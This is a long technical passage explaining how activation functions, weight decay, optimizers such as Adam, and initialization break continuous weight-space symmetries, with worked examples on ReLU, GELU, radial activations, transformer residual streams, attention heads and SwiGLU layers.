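# How activation functions, normalization and optimizers break continuous weight-space symmetries

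## Weight-space symmetries and when they leave neurons arbitrary

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In most architectures, many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A weight-space symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves this function the same. Under the strict definition in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a change g is a symmetry if the network's output f satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x.

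These symmetries matter to interpretability research, much of which studies single neurons to work out what a trained network computes and how. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer (the list of intermediate values between input and output), taken after the layer's activation function, a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers run many inputs through the network, pick out those that give a neuron a large value, and try to name what these inputs have in common. This procedure assumes that a single neuron is more useful to study than a random mixture of neurons. Some symmetries don't affect that assumption, but others make the neuron an arbitrary choice of axis.

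### A linear network with two neurons

The problem already appears in a network with no activation function at all (or, if one prefers, with the identity as its activation function). The first weight matrix W₁ maps the input x to the hidden layer, and the second, W₂, maps the hidden layer to the output, so the network computes W₂W₁x. For every invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁),

because A⁻¹ and A cancel in the middle. The network with weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ has different values in its hidden layer and the same output on every input.

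Suppose the two inputs are temperature and humidity, each of two neurons copies one input, so that W₁ is the identity matrix, and W₂ = (2, 1). The output is then 2 × temperature + humidity. If A is a rotation by about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the first neuron becomes 0.6 × temperature − 0.8 × humidity, the second becomes 0.8 × temperature + 0.6 × humidity, and the outgoing weights W₂A⁻¹ are (0.4, 2.2). On the input (1, 2), the neurons' values change from 1 and 2 to −1 and 2, but the output is still 4, since 2·1 + 1·2 = 0.4·(−1) + 2.2·2 = 4.

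The first neuron represents temperature in the first network but not in the second, even though both networks give the same output for every input. Any angle other than 53 degrees would also have left the outputs unchanged, and each angle gives a different pair of neurons.

### Permutation, rescaling and rotation

Not every symmetry leaves neurons arbitrary. The table shows the effects of three changes to the same small network, each with the input (1, 2), with and without a ReLU on the hidden layer.

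| Change | Incoming weights of the two neurons | Outgoing weights | Values before any ReLU | Output, linear | Output, with ReLU | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Swap the neurons | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Rescale the first neuron by 4 | (4, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 4 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 18.25 |
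| Rotate by 53° | (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 2.2) | −1 and 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 7 |

Swapping neurons is a discrete symmetry because n neurons have n! orderings, with no intermediate steps between them. As Zhao and colleagues put it, a discrete symmetry replicates a minimum of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) in many separate places. For interpretation, a permutation only changes the neurons' labels, so a neuron that represents temperature still does so after it moves to second position.

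Rescaling and rotation are continuous symmetries because either can be applied in arbitrarily small amounts, and the resulting networks of equal function form a connected set. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant. This changes the units in which the neuron measures temperature but not the neuron's direction. Rotation mixes neurons, which is why the question of which neuron does something has no answer in the linear network. Together, the two symmetries account for every possible A, since every invertible matrix factors into a rotation, a rescaling along the axes and a second rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

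The ReLU column shows how an activation function can remove this freedom. ReLU changes the −1 in the rotated network to 0, which moves the output to 4.4, and no single choice of outgoing weights corrects the output for every input. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) determines which symmetries remain for a range of activation functions by computing their intertwiner groups, the invertible maps that can be moved from before the activation function to after it. Every invertible map qualifies when the activation function is the identity, but only permutations and positive rescalings do when it is ReLU.

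### Four places where a symmetry can hold or break

Even when a rotation leaves the network's function unchanged, the axes can matter in a training run through the penalty added to the loss, the update rule that turns gradients into new weights, and the distribution of the initial weights.

If all four respected rotations, looking at individual neurons would be no better than looking at random mixtures of them. To see why, imagine two training runs that use the same data in the same order, with the second starting from a rotated copy of the first run's initial weights. Each step of the second run would be the rotated version of the corresponding step of the first, so the second run would end at the rotated network. The two starting points are equally probable, so the two trained networks would be too. Over many training runs, any property would therefore be as likely to hold of the first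 neuron as of a randomly chosen direction in the layer.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove a result of this kind by the same step-by-step induction. Their rotations act on the input data and the first layer, so the theorem does not cover hidden layers, but its conditions carry over well. Keeping the rotation symmetry requires something like plain gradient descent (with or without momentum), Gaussian initial weights, and at most a penalty on squared weights. For symmetry under all invertible linear maps, their examples are Newton's method, all-zero initial weights and no penalty, which is far from how people train large networks.

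Each ingredient can fail separately, and the table has an example for the penalty. Standard weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. That sum is 7 before and after the rotation but 18.25 after the rescaling, so this penalty breaks the rescaling symmetry and preserves the rotation symmetry. More generally, Bento and Seabra (2026) note in *GaugeQuant* that rotations preserve the sum of squares and general linear maps do not. A penalty on absolute values does depend on the axes, since the absolute weights sum to 5 in the original network and 5.4 in the rotated one.

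An update rule is equivariant to a symmetry if training from transformed weights gives the same run, transformed in the same way. Gradient descent is equivariant to rotations because the gradient rotates along with the weights. Adam, which is widely used to train large models, adjusts the step for each weight using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Squaring each entry of the gradient and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first, so Adam is not equivariant to rotations. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers whose starting weights differed only by such a symmetry. The two copies remained the same function under gradient descent, up to rounding error, but computed different functions from the first step under Adam.

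The initial weights are the least obvious of the four. If every weight is an independent Gaussian draw of the same variance, the probability of a neuron's incoming weights depends only on their overall length, so no direction stands out. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval fill a cube, which extends further toward its corners than toward its faces, so some directions do stand out. For gradient descent on fully connected networks, *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) derives symmetry under permutations of the input from independent, identically distributed weights, adds sign flips if the distribution is symmetric about zero, and extends this to rotations if it is Gaussian. It is less clear how much uniform initialization matters in practice, but the effect is probably weak in a wide layer, because a random mixture of many uniform numbers is close to Gaussian. *Do Words Matter?*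 (2026), a study of anomaly detection in images, names initialization and Adam as the main algorithmic reasons why two rotated copies of a model could train differently, but does not attribute the differences it observed to either one alone.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of axes for a layer. It is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from a random rotation of it. Any one of the four ingredients is enough to privilege a basis.

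The standard illustration of the term "privileged basis" comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). If we multiply all of a language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, by a random invertible matrix M and put M⁻¹ before the next weights, the model is identical even though every coordinate has changed. There is therefore no reason to study any particular coordinate of such an embedding. An activation function applied to each coordinate separately rules out this transformation, and Elhage et al. typically reserve the word "neuron" for axes that something in the model privileges in this way.

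The test for whether a layer's axes are special depends on what broke the rotation symmetry. If the network's function breaks it, rotating the layer in the trained network changes the output, even after compensating as well as possible in the next weights. If only the penalty, the update rule or the initial weights break it, the network computes the same thing in any rotated basis, and the axes' special status shows only in the statistics of the trained weights and activations.

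An axis can be privileged, in either sense, without being meaningful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Softmax Linear Units* that a coordinate-wise activation function makes it plausible that the features a network uses will line up with its neurons, but does not guarantee it. One neuron they describe lies on a privileged axis but responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. One proposed explanation for such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons and so cannot give each feature its own axis. A direction can also be meaningful without being privileged. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a usable gender direction in a space whose axes mean nothing.

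One might claim that the function singles out a neuron's axis, that training singles it out, or that the neuron stands for something a person could name. These claims are separate, and evidence for either of the first two is a reason to check the third but doesn't replace checking it.

### Where rotation survives in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has parts of each kind. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as layers around a shared channel. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back through another, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. MLP layers alternate with attention layers.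 An MLP layer maps the stream to a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies an activation function, and maps the result back. The coordinates of that hidden layer are the transformer's neurons. An attention layer has several heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's.

The activation function removes free rotation from the MLP's hidden layer, for the reason that the ReLU column showed. The residual stream has no activation function on it, and there the freedom survives. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream, undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, and the function stays as it was. It has to be one rotation for the whole model. The layers add their outputs together, and a sum of vectors written in different bases would be nonsense. *ARO* (2026) accordingly describes the symmetry as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the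 stream, and notes that RMSNorm, a common step that divides the vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, commutes with rotations. (Many normalization steps also include a learned multiplier for each coordinate, which complicates the picture.)

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained language model whose normalization they had modified to use a single shared multiplier. The test loss was about 3.02, and random rotations changed it only slightly, much less than retraining from a different random seed does. Training still privileged a basis, even though rotating the basis leaves the model's function unchanged. The stream's coordinates in their models did not look like random directions, because a few had values far larger than the rest.

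An attention head has even more freedom. For each token, the head computes a query vector W_Q x and a key vector W_K x, often with 64 or 128 coordinates each. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should attend to the second. This score depends on the weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K, which stays the same if W_Q is replaced by AW_Q and W_K by (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K, for any invertible A. The other half of the head behaves like the linear network above. It computes a value vector W_V x for each token, averages these vectors with weights derived from the scores, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Averaging commutes with linear maps, so only the product W_O W_V matters, and replacing W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. A single coordinate of a query, key or value vector is therefore as arbitrary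 as the thermometer neuron was.

The head as a whole is not arbitrary, because each head turns its own scores into attention weights through a nonlinear softmax, which prevents a rotation from mixing one head with another. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, for almost all values of the layer's weights, an attention layer's only symmetries are reordering the heads and applying one invertible map to each head's query-key pair and another to its value-output pair.

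Many current models reduce the query-key freedom with rotary position encoding, which rotates successive pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to the token's position. A map A must now commute with all these rotations, and Tran and colleagues show that only maps that rotate and rescale within each pair do. For a head with 128 coordinates, this cuts the query-key freedom from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128. The function then determines 64 planes but not the axes within each plane. Rotary encoding doesn't change the value-output freedom.

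Even when a head's coordinates are arbitrary, it can be described by quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged. In models without rotary encoding, the obvious ones are the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. For models with rotary encoding, Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives a single number that measures how strongly a head can couple to the position signal. Across four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this number had a rank correlation between −0.55 and −0.74 with how far a head acts as an induction head, one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Bento computed the number from the weights, without running the models on any text or choosing which of a head's coordinates to examine.

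## Elementwise activation functions

An MLP applies a nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of its hidden layer separately, unlike an attention head, which applies no such function to its query and value vectors. The choice of σ determines how much of the linear layer's freedom remains, and the intertwiner groups that Godfrey and colleagues computed give most of the answer.

### The intertwiner group

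Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b, applies σ to each coordinate of z, and multiplies the result by outgoing weights V. If we multiply W and b by an invertible matrix A, the activation function receives Az in place of z. The outgoing weights can compensate for this if there is one invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

Replacing V with VB⁻¹ then restores the original output, since VB⁻¹σ(Az) = Vσ(z). The intertwiner group of σ is the set of all matrices A for which such a B exists.

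For the usual activation functions, each A has only one candidate for B. ReLU leaves the axis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so setting z to each in turn shows that each column of B must be the corresponding column of A with its negative entries set to zero. We still need to check whether this B works for every other z.

### ReLU step by step

ReLU commutes with permutations because it treats every coordinate in the same way. It commutes with positive rescalings because max(0, az) = a·max(0, z) whenever a is positive. It also commutes with combinations of the two, as in a small example from Godfrey and colleagues. Let A have rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), so that it doubles the first coordinate and swaps the two. For z = (3, −1), Az is (−1, 6), and ReLU turns this into (0, 6). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which A also maps to (0, 6).

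Let A be the 53-degree rotation from the temperature and humidity network, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The only candidate for B has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For z = (1, 1), rotating first gives (−0.2, 1.4), which ReLU turns into (0, 1.4). Applying ReLU first leaves z unchanged, and B then maps it to (0.6, 1.4). The first coordinates differ, so no matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z.

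No other choice of B would work either. ReLU turns the input z = (0, −1) into (0, 0), which every matrix maps to (0, 0). But rotating z first gives (0.8, −0.6), which ReLU turns into (0.8, 0).

The same reasoning applies to every A. ReLU sends z to zero exactly when z has no positive coordinate. Since B is invertible, Bσ(z) is zero exactly when σ(z) is zero. So Az must have no positive coordinate exactly when z has none, which means that A maps the negative quadrant (in n dimensions, the negative orthant) onto itself. A linear map that does this must send the quadrant's edges, which are the negative half-axes, to each other. A can therefore only reorder the axes and scale each by a positive factor. A rotation of the plane fails because it moves the quadrant. This includes a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends axes to axes but sends one positive half-axis to a negative one.

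The weight-space symmetries of a linear layer with 4,096 neurons have 4,096², or about 16.8 million, continuous degrees of freedom. ReLU reduces these to 4,096, one rescaling per neuron, and weight decay removes most of those by balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

### Other activation functions

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, has no region where it is exactly zero, so the quadrant argument does not apply. Godfrey and colleagues use a more general one based on slopes. For the first coordinate of a two-neuron layer, the condition on A and B is

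σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁σ(z₁) + b₂σ(z₂).

Differentiating with respect to z₁ gives

a₁σ′(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁σ′(z₁).

If we hold z₁ fixed and vary z₂, the right side stays constant. Unless a₁ or a₂ is zero, the left side changes, because the slope of σ is not the same everywhere. So no row of A can have two nonzero entries. Since A is invertible, it must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix. The argument covers any σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points and whose graph is not a straight line.

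This reduces the problem to finding, for a single neuron, the multipliers a for which some b satisfies σ(az) = bσ(z) for all z. SiLU multiplies z by its sigmoid s(z), so the condition becomes az·s(az) = bz·s(z), and s(az)/s(z) must be constant. At z = 0 the ratio is 1, so s(az) = s(z) everywhere and a = 1. The same steps work for GELU, with the cumulative normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) shows that a can be 1 or −1 for tanh and sine.

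| Activation function | Multipliers a that pass through (besides permutations) | Multiplier b afterwards | Can a bias absorb a sign flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every invertible matrix, not only multipliers | The same matrix | No need |
| ReLU | Any a > 0 | a | No |
| Leaky ReLU, negative slope between 0 and 1 | Any a > 0 | a | No |
| Sigmoid | Only 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Tanh | 1 and −1 | a | No need |
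| Sine | 1 and −1 | a | No need |
| GELU, SiLU | Only 1 | 1 | No |
| Power zᵈ, with d ≥ 2 | Any a ≠ 0 | aᵈ | No need |

The last column matters because the definition of the intertwiner group allows a matrix after the activation function but no added constant. The sigmoid satisfies s(z) = 1 − s(−z), so a neuron with outgoing weight v contributes v·s(z) = v − v·s(−z). We can reverse the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, add v to the next layer's bias, and get the same function. Sigmoid networks with biases therefore have the same sign flips as tanh networks, which is consistent with the identity tanh(z) = 2s(2z) − 1. ReLU, GELU and SiLU instead satisfy σ(−z) = σ(z) − z. The z term varies with the input, so no bias can absorb it.

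With tanh, a neuron's axis is fixed but its sign is arbitrary, so a neuron that is high for hot weather is interchangeable with one that is high for cold weather. With ReLU or GELU, the sign is fixed too.

Accounting for sign flips can improve models that take another network's weights as input. In one task, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained such models on networks with sine activations, each of which stored a single picture of a piece of clothing. The model had to name the type of clothing from the weights alone. The best earlier model, which respected permutations but not sign flips, was right 68.9% of the time, while one that respected both was right 80.8% of the time. Adding randomly sign-flipped copies to the training data of the older models brought the best of them to only 72.0%.

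The table doesn't show how close some functions come to having a larger group. GELU has no rescaling symmetry, but it is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero. Godfrey and colleagues measured the gap between GELU(az) and a·GELU(z) for normally distributed z. For large a, its root-mean-square size is about 0.127a, roughly a fifth of the typical size of a·GELU(z). So rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function, but less than one might expect from "only 1" in the table.

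### Recovering the axes from the group

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. They also show that the axes can be recovered from the group, because if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays to itself, each of those rays lies along an axis, in the positive or negative direction.

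Doubling the first coordinate moves the diagonal ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (2, 1), tripling it moves the diagonal to the ray through (3, 1), and so on. A set that contained the diagonal would therefore also have to contain infinitely many other rays. A ray along an axis stays where it is under all of these stretches.

The paper suggests that this might justify the habit of interpreting single neurons, and it tests the idea by counting nameable neurons before and after a rotation. But the argument does not extend to every activation function, because the second half of the theorem relies on the rescalings, and GELU's group contains only permutations. In two dimensions, permutations leave the diagonal ray in place and send the ray through (2, 1) only to itself or to the ray through (1, 2). GELU's group therefore preserves many finite sets of rays and does not pick out the axes,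 even though GELU acts along them just as ReLU does. The function itself singles out the axes of a GELU layer, and having fewer symmetries does not make them easier to recover.

### Rotating a trained network

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the transformations on a five-layer convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images with about 87% accuracy. They chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix A, so that A acted just before the ReLU. A was either a random member of the ReLU group (a permutation with random positive rescalings) or a random rotation. They froze the network up to and including that layer, retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (as long as the original training), and measured the remaining drop in accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty.

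As the theory predicts, the penalty over ten repetitions was much smaller for members of the ReLU group than for rotations. The retraining makes this result more informative than a check of the algebra, because the later layers could have learned an approximate repair. The result is still evidence about the function rather than about meaning. The frozen layers had learned to put useful information on the positive side of zero along particular axes, and rotation moves some of that information to the negative side, which ReLU sets to zero.

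A second experiment is relevant to whether training uses these axes. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random seed, through a small adjustable map. When the map could be any linear map plus a constant, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which averaged 91.3%. When it could only reorder and rescale the channels (a convolutional network's counterpart of neurons), accuracy fell by less than 10 points at all but one layer. Low-rank maps did worse, even those with more adjustable parameters.

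The two networks evidently ended up with partly the same axes. If training had left each network in a random rotation, one network's channels would be random mixtures of the other's, and reordering could not have matched them this well. The remaining gap suggests that many channels in one network had no single counterpart in the other.

### Symmetries the group misses

The intertwiner group contains the changes that the next layer can undo whatever its weights are. A particular network can have further symmetries, because its output may not depend on everything in the hidden layer. The bias-absorbed flip of the sigmoid was a mild case. A more serious one uses squared activations, for which the table allows only permutations and rescalings. Suppose the network adds its squared neurons into a single output:

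f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (wₙ·x)² = |Wx|².

If each neuron squares its input and the network sums the results, the output is |Wx|². Rotations preserve length, so replacing W with QW leaves the output unchanged for every rotation Q. For example, if W is the identity and the input is (2, 1), the output is 4 + 1 = 5. After a 53-degree rotation, the neurons receive 0.4 and 2.2, and the output is still 0.16 + 4.84 = 5. The choice of neurons is therefore as arbitrary as in a linear network, even though the activation function is elementwise and nonlinear.

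This is consistent with the slope argument, because the matrix B has to reproduce every coordinate of the hidden layer, whereas this output depends only on their sum. A second output that weights the two neurons by 2 and 1 would give 9 before the rotation and 5.16 after it. In general, two outputs are enough to rule out every symmetry except permutations and rescalings if the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, the first output has no zero weights, and the ratio between the two outputs' weights differs from neuron to neuron. Exact rotation symmetry of this kind is therefore unlikely in a layer that feeds many outputs. But to conclude that the neurons are not arbitrary because the activation function is elementwise, we also need an assumption about what the next layer does.

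ReLU networks can have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden symmetries. Their example is a neuron with a single input and an incoming weight of zero. It outputs zero on every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling connects the two settings. Their survey reports a proof that two-layer ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries if no two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. In experiments they cite, hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper. Under known conditions, permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks.

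More transformations of the weights preserve the output if we consider only the inputs in a particular dataset. Suppose that two ReLU neurons have such large biases that their pre-activations are positive on every input in the dataset, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. We can rotate their incoming weights, raise the biases until both pre-activations are positive again, and correct the outgoing weights and the next layer's bias to compensate. The output stays the same on the whole dataset, though it may differ on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues call this a data-dependent symmetry, and it is not a weight-space symmetry in the strict sense. Still, a researcher who studied the two neurons on that dataset would find no reason in the network's outputs to prefer their axes over rotated ones.

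### Nearly linear layers

The always-positive neurons are an extreme case of a layer that operates almost linearly. The intertwiner group cannot register "almost", since a matrix either belongs to it or does not. Leaky ReLU shows the problem well. It leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope k, and for any k between 0 and 1 its group is the same as ReLU's. But it can be rewritten as

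σ(z) = (1 + k)/2 · z + (1 − k)/2 · |z|.

The first term commutes with every rotation, so only the second breaks the symmetry. At k = 0.9, the function is 0.95z + 0.05|z|. Applying a rotation R before the activation function instead of after it produces an error of (1 − k)/2 · (|Rz| − R|z|), with absolute values taken coordinate by coordinate. At k = 0.9, this error is a tenth of the error for ordinary ReLU, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as k approaches 1. The symmetry group stays the same until k reaches 1, where it expands to include every invertible matrix.

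Tanh behaves similarly for small inputs. At z = 0.1, tanh(z) differs from z by about a third of a percent, so a tanh layer whose inputs stay that small passes rotations almost unchanged.

Godfrey and colleagues have some data on whether the effect on training depends on the size of the symmetry break or only on its existence. They repeated the joining experiment on a deeper network, using leaky ReLUs with different slopes. The penalty for restricting the map to reordering and rescaling was similar for slopes well below 1. At a slope of 1, and to a lesser extent at 0.9, the penalty no longer varied much from layer to layer. The networks' accuracy also fell, from 89.4% at a slope of 0.1 to 73.0% at 0.9 and 41.8% at 1, and Godfrey and colleagues found the results hard to interpret. When the break is weak, training probably favors the axes only slightly, but this experiment cannot establish that.

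### Radial activation functions

A layer can also be strongly nonlinear without breaking rotation symmetry at all. A radial activation function multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length:

σ(z) = g(|z|) · z.

A rotation R does not change the length of z, so an activation of the form σ(z) = g(|z|) · z satisfies σ(Rz) = g(|z|) · Rz = Rσ(z) and commutes with every rotation. One example is a radial version of tanh, which keeps the direction of z and replaces its length by tanh(|z|). It maps (1, 2) to about (0.44, 0.87). If we rotate the input to (−1, 2), the output is about (−0.44, 0.87), which is the first output rotated by the same angle.

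An ordinary network thus lacks rotation symmetry because it applies the nonlinearity separately to each coordinate, and nonlinearity alone would not break the symmetry. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses the rotation symmetry that radial activations preserve to make a layer's weight matrix diagonal. It first factors the matrix into a rotation, a diagonal matrix and a second rotation. If the activations on both sides of the layer are radial, the two rotations can move into the neighboring layers' weights. The layer then keeps only the diagonal matrix, so each of its inputs connects to exactly one output.

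Bird tested this on image classifiers with a middle layer of 100 by 100 weights. Rewriting that layer in diagonal form changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. Removing the 50 neurons with the smallest diagonal entries changed the outputs by about 4%, and removing 75 changed them by about 63%. The diagonal form gives directions that one can rank by how much they matter, even though individual neurons in such a network are arbitrary. Those directions come from the trained weights and could point anywhere after another training run. Bird treats the radial tanh as a placeholder and does not argue that it is the best choice for accuracy.

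### Moving the axes

If the activation function is what makes the standard axes special, then applying it along different axes should make those special instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, ran this experiment. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ, one can define

σ(z) = tanh(z·b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(z·bₙ)bₙ,

which is ordinary tanh along rotated axes. Bird trained fully connected autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR images. The activation function acted along axes unrelated to the standard ones.

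The rest of the training setup did not favor any rotation. It used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights, and no penalty or normalization. The task was reconstruction because a classifier's outputs, with one coordinate per class, would have introduced preferred axes. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the compressed vector, so the limited range of tanh could not directly affect that vector.

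To measure alignment, Bird rotated a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the plane containing two of the favored axes, and measured the share of compressed vectors inside it at each angle. If the vectors cluster along the axes, the share peaks whenever the cone points along one. In a network with a 24-dimensional compressed vector, the share was low before training. After training, it rose and fell in step with the favored axes. The share varied by around 90 percentage points in some planes, but by close to zero in many others.

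The most important comparison used a single trained network and three sets of planes. Planes through the axes favored by the activation function gave a clear signal, planes through random axes gave none, and planes through the standard axes gave only one small peak, which was not aligned with those axes. The fact that pixel values lie in a box aligned with the input's standard axes cannot explain why the compressed vectors lined up with axes in an unrelated orientation.

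This is stronger evidence than the joined networks gave, because the effect moved when Bird moved its supposed cause. It also shows that a basis special to the function can become special to training even when neither the optimizer nor the initial weights favor any axes.

The pattern was less regular elsewhere, and some networks showed a signal only with a wider cone. When Bird used one more favored direction than there were dimensions, spread evenly, the vectors in the smaller networks clustered between the favored directions rather than along them, while those in the larger networks aligned with them as before. So the activation function's axes organized the representation but did not always attract it. A few hand-picked axes seemed to correspond to nameable features, such as the presence of sky or water, though Bird presents this finding as preliminary.

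These experiments always had some set of favored axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) tested what happens without any by comparing ordinary tanh with the radial version in autoencoders that otherwise had no favored axes. The two functions agree along the axes and differ elsewhere. At (1, 1), for instance, ordinary tanh gives (0.76, 0.76) and radial tanh gives (0.63, 0.63).

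Representations tended to collapse into separate clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but to remain continuous with radial tanh. A family of functions based on leaky ReLU gave a similar contrast, which suggests that the symmetry mattered more than the shape of tanh. Because clusters can also come from the data, and a network with radial activations can still form them where the task requires it, Bird looked for the same arrangement recurring across networks trained on the same data.

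Bird proposes that interpretable neurons may result from axis-dependent activation functions. The comparison partly supports this proposal, since such functions pull representations toward arrangements defined by the axes, but it leaves open whether a cluster on an axis corresponds to one concept. The clustering may also have a downside, as it was associated with higher reconstruction error in preliminary results.

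## Gated units such as SwiGLU

Most current open-weight language models do not apply an activation function to a single hidden layer in the way the last section assumed. Their MLP layers compute two linear maps of the same input, apply an activation function to one of them, and multiply the results. The most common version, SwiGLU, comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. The layer computes

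W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron is now one coordinate of that product. It has a row in W_gate and a row in W_up, which both read the input, and a column in W_down, which is the direction it writes. These layers usually have no biases.

### One neuron in numbers

Suppose a neuron has gate row (1, 0), up row (1, −2) and a single output with down weight 2. On the input (1, 2), the gate row gives 1, which SiLU turns into 0.73, and the up row gives −3. The neuron's value is therefore −2.19, and it adds −4.39 to the output. An ordinary SiLU neuron never goes below about −0.28, but the up value is unbounded, so a gated neuron can take large values of either sign.

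The table covers four changes to this neuron's weights. ReGLU uses ReLU instead of SiLU, and a bilinear layer has no activation function. GeGLU, which uses GELU, follows the same pattern as SwiGLU with slightly different numbers.

| Change | Gate value before activation | Up value | Down weight | SwiGLU output | ReGLU output | Bilinear output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −3 | 2 | −4.39 | −6 | −6 |
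| Up row × −4, down weight ÷ −4 | 1 | 12 | −0.5 | −4.39 | −6 | −6 |
| Gate row × 2, down weight ÷ 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −5.28 | −6 | −6 |
| Gate row and down weight × −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1.61 | 0 | −6 |
| Swap the gate and up rows | −3 | 1 | 2 | −0.28 | 0 | −6 |

### Deriving the symmetries

The up row has no activation function after it, so multiplying it by any nonzero constant multiplies the neuron's value by the same constant, and dividing the down column by that constant undoes the change. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) states the symmetry for a whole layer, with any invertible diagonal matrix on the up branch. The constants can be negative, whereas ReLU's rescaling symmetry requires positive ones.

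The gate row has no such freedom in SwiGLU or GeGLU, because SiLU and GELU have no rescaling symmetry. ReLU does, so a ReGLU neuron has two independent rescalings. (*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* defines SwiGLU more generally, with a number β inside the sigmoid, but fixes β at 1 in its transformers. If β were a trained weight for each neuron, it could absorb a change in the gate row's length, and the second rescaling would return.)

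We still need to rule out mixtures of neurons. Suppose we multiply W_gate by an invertible matrix A and W_up by an invertible matrix C, and some matrix B after the product has the same effect. For neuron i, with gate values g and up values u, this requires

σ(a_i1 g_1 + … + a_in g_n) · (c_i1 u_1 + … + c_in u_n) = b_i1 σ(g_1)u_1 + … + b_in σ(g_n)u_n

for all g and u. If we set every up value except u_k to zero, what remains is

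c_ik σ(a_i1 g_1 + … + a_in g_n) = b_ik σ(g_k).

If c_ik is not zero, the left side can depend only on g_k, so a_ik is the only nonzero entry in row i of A. That cannot hold for two different values of k, so row i of C also has a single nonzero entry, in the same position. The gate and up rows must therefore undergo the same permutation.

This argument also holds when σ is linear. Removing the activation function from an ordinary MLP makes every rotation of its hidden layer a symmetry, but removing it from a gated layer does not, because the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication is not preserved under most rotations. As with the intertwiner group, the argument covers only changes that the next weights can undo whatever their values are, and a particular layer can have additional symmetries.

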